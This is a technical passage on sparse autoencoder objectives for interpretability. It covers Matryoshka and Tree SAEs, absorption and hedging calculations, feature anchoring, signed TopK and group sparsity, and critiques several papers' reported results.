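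Steering (pushing an activation along a latent's direction to change the output) doesn't require that direction to be exactly right. If a latent has a cosine of 0.7 with a true feature, adding 10 units of the latent adds 7 units of the feature and about 7 units of something else. The output may well still change as intended, and a larger push can make up for the imperfect direction. The extra component matters only if it has side effects that the researcher measures. This would explain why the soft-frozen decoder could match the trained one at editing without recovering the features.

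Successful steering also doesn't show that a latent is the best way to control a concept. CLaS-Bench tests how well a steering method makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language while staying relevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that steering through an autoencoder's latents scored 42.3, while steering with a direction computed directly from the model's activations scored 84.5. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

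An edit can even work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), in which the edited direction combines a part that varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output with a part that affects the output but is normally inactive. Copying the activation along this direction from one input to another transfers the concept's signal to the normally inactive part, which changes the answer as predicted.

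Average scores also hide differences between latents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and measured each latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input. The ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total, and more than 30% in some autoencoders. The most dominant latents were less interpretable than the rest, and more often had nearly the same decoder direction as another latent. Interpretability tests usually sample latents at random and weight them equally, so the average score can be good even when the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction are poorly described.

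## Which changes to the objective improve recovery?

Absorbing dictionaries, tilted pairs and rotated directions can all reconstruct the activations exactly, so a new objective can rule them out only if it depends on something besides the accuracy of the full reconstruction. Any such addition relies on an assumption about the true features and can cause new errors where that assumption is false.

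### Reconstructing with part of the dictionary

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced a remedy for nested features in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Their loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions,

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + …,

where x̂₁ uses only the first block of latents, x̂₂ uses the first two blocks, and so on. The first block does best with features that are common and strong. The added assumption is that these are also the general ones.

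The nested pair shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first block contains one latent and the second block contains another. On an input with both parent and child, the first latent is inactive in the absorbing dictionary, so the first reconstruction has a squared error of 2. In the true dictionary, the first latent reconstructs the parent and the error is 1. Full absorption therefore adds 1 to this error each time the child occurs but lowers an L1 penalty by only 0.59λ, so the true dictionary has the lower loss for any λ below about 1.7.

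However, the true dictionary isn't the best one either. The first latent is on its own in the first reconstruction, so it gains by including some of the child, just as a latent does in a dictionary that is too narrow. Suppose that the child occurs in a fraction f of the parent's inputs, and leave out the offset and the L1 penalty. The loss is then lowest when both latents turn by an angle θ, where

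tan 2θ = f/(1 − f).

In this example, the Matryoshka loss replaces absorption with hedging. At f = 0.2, the angle is 7 degrees and the average loss per parent input is 0.175, compared with 0.2 for the true dictionary and 0.4 for the absorbing one. At f = 0.5, the angle increases to 22.5 degrees.

A smaller weight on the first reconstruction reduces the hedging but lets absorption return. With f = 0.2, lowering that weight from 1 to 0.1 reduces the angle to 1.3 degrees. But in a separate calculation with λ = 0.1, the same change makes the parent's latent lose about 34% of its strength when the child is present, instead of 5%.

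Matryoshka autoencoders have had mixed results in tests against known features. On the Linear Representation Bench, which has no nested features, they did about as well as TopK. On SynthSAEBench, which does have them, they ranked first in one study and last in another.

### Keeping the parent active

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues assigns each latent below the top layer at most one parent from a higher layer, and a latent can be active only when its parent is. The loss again adds up the reconstruction errors from using the top layer alone, the top two layers, and so on. During training, the method periodically moves dead child latents to parents whose inputs have a large total loss.

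This rule forbids the simplest form of absorption, in which the parent's latent is off while its child's latent is on. It allows partial absorption, because the parent's latent only has to be above zero. The sum of errors discourages partial absorption but causes the same hedging as before. In the two-latent example, the latents turned by 7 degrees satisfy the rule, since the second is active only when the first is.

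This approach assumes that features form a tree. The word "short" starts with S, is an adjective and describes size, so a feature for it could have three parents, but a tree allows only one. If a child is assigned to a parent that is sometimes absent when the child is present, the child's latent has to stay off on those inputs, which makes the reconstruction worse.

Cao and colleagues also propose a score for whether a parent and child belong together. They train a linear probe to predict when the child's latent is active, then take the smaller of the probe's cosines with the two decoder directions. The score filters out some unrelated pairs, such as the latents for time words and political parties. But the probe is trained on the latent's own activity, so the score can't show that the latent is correct. It can also penalise a correct pair. If parent and child are perpendicular, the direction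 that best separates v₁ + v₂ from v₁ and from zero is v₂. The correct pair then scores 0, while a pair whose parent is hedged by 7 degrees scores 0.12.

According to Cao and colleagues, Tree SAEs match or outperform TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on reconstruction, splitting and absorption, and find more coherent parent-child pairs. These measurements come from language models, so they are proxies for recovery.

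### Penalising similar latents

Jin and colleagues argue that absorption persists because ordinary sparsity penalties treat each input separately. They instead measure each latent's activity over a whole batch by taking the square root of the sum of its squared activation strengths, then add the results for two similar latents.

Take a batch with m inputs that contain only the parent and n that contain both features, all at strength 1. If the child's latent points along v₂ + δv₁, as in the earlier path to absorption, the penalty for the pair is

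√(m + n(1 − δ)²) + √(n(1 + δ²)).

With m = 80 and n = 20, the penalty is 14.5 for the true dictionary and 15.3 for full absorption, but it is lowest, at 14.1, for partial absorption with δ = 1/3. In general, the minimum is at δ = 1/(1 + √(m/n)). If the child occurs in more than half of the parent's inputs, full absorption has a lower penalty than the true dictionary.

Jin and colleagues' guarantee therefore applies only when the absorbed share is above a threshold. In the autoencoders they checked, which had 65,536 latents, 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs met this condition. The ratio that replaces m/n when strengths vary had a median of about 82, which puts the minimum near δ = 0.1. So for a typical pair, this penalty would reduce severe absorption but not remove it.

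The method also pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, and multiplies the pair's penalty by their squared cosine, or by zero if the cosine is negative. Perpendicular latents then have no penalty, so the true dictionary minimizes this term. For a small tilt δ, the weighted penalty grows with δ², while an L1 penalty falls in proportion to δ, so a little absorption would still lower the total.

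The weighting treats latents with similar directions as redundant. This is reasonable for "mathematics" and "algebra" if the network uses one feature for both. But if a network stores two distinct features at a small angle, the same term pushes their latents to merge or move apart. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction, but they again measured these on language models. At this width, an exact search for every latent's nearest neighbour also requires comparing about two billion pairs.

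### Weighting the reconstruction error

Cui and colleagues address interference, where overlapping features cancel and errors in their strengths don't show up in the reconstruction. Their loss is

‖Γ(x − x̂)‖²,

where Γ multiplies each coordinate of the error by its own weight. They recommend small weights for coordinates that mix many features, and weights near 1 for the others. The aim is to bring the loss closer to the error in the feature strengths.

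The paper's own examples show the limits of this. In the opposite-pair example, the strengths are wrong, but the reconstruction error is zero whatever the weights are. In the triangle example, the relevant weight would have to be about 4 for the reconstruction error to match the error in the strengths, but the rule recommends a weight below 1.

The formula behind the rule is also faulty. Cui and colleagues derive it as if each feature had its own weight, but the weights apply to the activation's coordinates, and there are fewer coordinates than features. Changing one coordinate's weight affects every feature with a nonzero component along that coordinate.

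The paper tests the loss on data with 200 known features in 20 dimensions, setting each weight to the variance of its coordinate. When features were not very sparse, the weighted autoencoder had a lower error in the feature strengths than the ordinary one, and about the same reconstruction error. The paper shows this only in plots. The weighting evidently helped on these data, though the derivation doesn't explain why.

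On Pythia-160M, the weighted loss raised automated interpretability scores at all 12 layers, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points and by 3.8 on average. With a milder weighting, the average gain was about 1.4 points, and scores fell slightly at two layers. The paper computes the weights from the variances of the latents, but the loss needs one weight per coordinate, so it isn't clear which weights the experiment used. The gain is also weak evidence of recovery, since latents from random transformers can score well on automated interpretability tests.

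In an image experiment, the weights and the final score were both based on how often the inputs that most activate a unit belong to one class. This overlap could explain some of the gain in the score, but not all of it, because weights based on variance also improved the score. The weighting takes very little compute, but it adds the assumption that variance or class consistency identifies the coordinates worth reconstructing.

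### Training on the model's output

The network itself can also determine which errors count. Braun, Taylor and colleagues developed this idea in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). They put the reconstruction back into the language model and compare its next-token predictions with the original ones. The loss is

KL(p, p̂) + λ‖z‖₁,

where p and p̂ are the two sets of predicted probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree. Another version also compares activations in later layers.

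For small errors, the divergence is approximately a weighted squared error, (x − x̂)ᵀF(x − x̂)/2, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. The end-to-end loss thus resembles that of Cui and colleagues, but its weights depend on this sensitivity instead of on variance. An error in a direction that doesn't affect the output adds nothing to the loss, so the dictionary needs no latents for structure that later layers don't use.

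This addresses a weakness of ordinary reconstruction, but it doesn't prevent absorption. The absorbing dictionary reconstructs v₁ and v₁ + v₂ exactly, so its divergence is zero, and its L1 penalty is still lower than the true dictionary's. Tilted pairs and other dictionaries that reconstruct the data exactly also have zero divergence.

End-to-end training can also create a new ambiguity, because different activations may lead to the same predictions. A reconstruction can then preserve the output by a route through the later layers that the network doesn't normally use. Comparing the later activations it produces with the original ones limits this. End-to-end training also takes more compute, because every step runs the later layers forwards and backwards, while ordinary training needs only the activations.

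A lower divergence at a given L0 shows that the latents preserve more of what the output depends on. Like reconstruction error, however, divergence is a proxy for recovery, and training can lower it while learning the wrong directions.

### Fixing some directions in advance

If the data and the objective leave several dictionaries possible, outside knowledge can rule some out. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty for the distance between the first k latents and k known feature directions:

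λₐ(‖E₁₋ₖ − A‖² + ‖D₁₋ₖ − A‖²).

Here A contains the known directions, and the penalty applies to both the encoder and decoder weights of the corresponding latents. For a known parent feature, this would directly counteract absorption, which requires the parent's encoder to subtract the child feature. Anchoring other features in the dictionary is a less direct remedy for an unknown feature.

On the Linear Representation Bench, Tang and colleagues used some of the true directions as anchors and counted recovery only among the others.

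| Autoencoder | Recovered without anchors | Recovered with anchors |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |

The score excludes the anchored features, so it fairly tests whether anchoring helps with the rest. The exact percentages match whole numbers of features out of 970, which suggests 30 anchors, but the paper repeats the same figures in its follow-up experiments and gives the number as 100. TopK recovers about 26 more features with anchoring. In nine further comparisons with different amounts of overlap between features, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders always improved, by 1.4 to 6 percentage points.

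For TopK, choosing k well had a larger effect than anchoring. At k = 128, anchoring raised recovery by only 1.3 percentage points, while lowering k to 32 gave full recovery without anchors. At k = 64, anchoring made recovery slightly worse. The largest gain was for JumpReLU, whose recovery rose from 11.8% to 74.8% on data with about five active features per input. Part of that increase comes from the 0.95 recovery threshold, since the average best cosine rose only from 0.89 to 0.97.

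Another experiment's figures for anchored L1 autoencoders can't be used as evidence until someone explains two discrepancies. The experiment reports 100% recovery of 800 features, but the average best cosine in the same row is 0.436, which is below the recovery threshold. If every feature had a match above the threshold, the average would be above it too. At 1,000 features, the experiment reports 85.5% recovery for the same design that recovers nothing in the main results.

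Tang and colleagues also tested anchoring on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. They had no true features to compare against, so they averaged the embeddings of the images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used 30 of these class means as anchors and measured recovery against the class means. Anchoring raised the share that a TopK autoencoder matched from zero to 24.1%, and the average best cosine similarity from 0.52 to 0.85.

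The paper states that the synthetic test excluded anchored features, but doesn't say whether the CLIP test excluded anchored classes. The percentages don't show whether it did, because they don't correspond to a whole number of classes out of either 1,000 or 970. Even if the score included all 30 anchored classes, they could account for at most 3 of the 24 percentage points.

A more serious problem with the unanchored classes is that Tang and colleagues do not subtract the overall average before computing the class means. Any component common to all the images appears in every mean, which makes the means more similar. A latent fixed to the mean for one parrot may then match other birds, or even unrelated classes, without the autoencoder having learned anything about them. Scoring the 30 anchors alone against the other 970 means would be a simple control.

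A class mean isn't necessarily a feature either. The average parrot embedding probably combines features for birds, feathers, colours and typical backgrounds. The CLIP result shows that anchoring moves a dictionary towards human categories, which the added term rewards, but not that CLIP represents each category with its own direction.

### Signed latents and less overlap

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to the autoencoder, aiming for independent training runs to learn the same dictionary. First, TopK keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values, so latents can be negative and one latent can replace two that point in opposite directions. Second, they add a penalty to the loss, with weight 0.1, on overlap among the 2k strongest latents for each input. Third, they replace the encoder's single matrix multiplication with a five-step encoder.

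The table compares pairs of runs. "Same latents active" is the number of latents active in both runs' codes divided by the number active in at least one.

| Autoencoder | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: cosine | Synthetic: same latents active | Pythia: error | Pythia: cosine | Pythia: same latents active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 11% | 0.166 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Signed TopK | 0.318 | 0.94 | 49% | 0.177 | 0.87 | 63% |
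| With overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.93 | 49% | 0.179 | 0.86 | 53% |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.001 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 0.148 | 0.80 | 38% |

These scores compare the two runs only with each other. Nelson and colleagues knew the true directions in the synthetic data, so comparing the runs with those directions would have given better evidence. Still, the last design has the correct width and number of active latents and reconstructs the data almost perfectly, so it has probably found something very close to the true dictionary.

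The synthetic data also favour signed latents by construction, because the strengths can be positive or negative. On Pythia, signed latents again improved agreement, although reconstruction got slightly worse. But if a network stores two features in opposite directions, as the toy network did, signed latents would merge them.

The overlap penalty assumes that features active together are nearly perpendicular. On Pythia it made the learned directions less similar, as intended, but reduced agreement between the encoders' codes from 63% to 53%. When matching pursuit computed the codes from the learned dictionary, the penalty raised agreement from 40% to 47%. The five-step encoder then gave the lowest error and the worst agreement of the four designs. Nelson and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem.

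Their theorem on agreement between runs also requires low error and little overlap. While checking the proof in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, they found that one assumption was too weak and replaced it. The guarantee becomes precise only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and the error on Pythia is far from zero.

The changed designs showed little benefit in practical tests. Classifiers that used the latents had an accuracy of 0.909 with ordinary TopK and 0.906 to 0.908 with the changed designs. In a test of removing misleading correlations, ordinary TopK scored 0.38 and the full design 0.29. Training the full design took about five hours instead of four.

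### Sparsity over groups of latents

For features that fill a plane or a larger subspace, the remedy is to count subspaces instead of single directions. Group sparsity divides the latents into groups and replaces the L1 penalty with

λ(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + …),

where zᵢ now contains all the strengths in group i and ‖zᵢ‖ is its ordinary length. Using several latents from one group costs less than using the same strengths in different groups.

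Penalizing latents in groups solves the circle problem, at least in theory, if the latents within every group must be perpendicular. Two perpendicular signed latents in one group can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 at a penalty of exactly λ. No dictionary that meets the requirement can reconstruct these points exactly at a lower penalty, so the objective no longer rewards adding more and more latents around the circle. Without the requirement, two nearly identical latents in one group could each supply about half of a point, for a penalty of only about 0.71λ, and the objective would again reward extra latents. The two perpendicular latents can rotate within their plane without changing the loss, but this does no harm if the plane itself is the feature.

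Rotation within a group matters if the plane contains two separate features. Suppose a parent and its child share a group. When both are present, the true dictionary has a penalty of √2λ, the same as the absorbing dictionary, so the objective no longer rewards absorption. But rotating the two signed latents also leaves the objective unchanged, so it can no longer distinguish parent and child from any other pair of axes in their plane.

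Group sparsity also rewards putting features that often occur together into the same group, even if the network uses them separately. Researchers have to choose the group size before training, although nobody knows how many dimensions most features have. If GPT-2's unstable latents cover reproducible subspaces, as Gerasimov and colleagues propose, groups could make those subspaces easier to find. Researchers would still have to test how the network uses the directions inside a group to know whether it is one feature or several.
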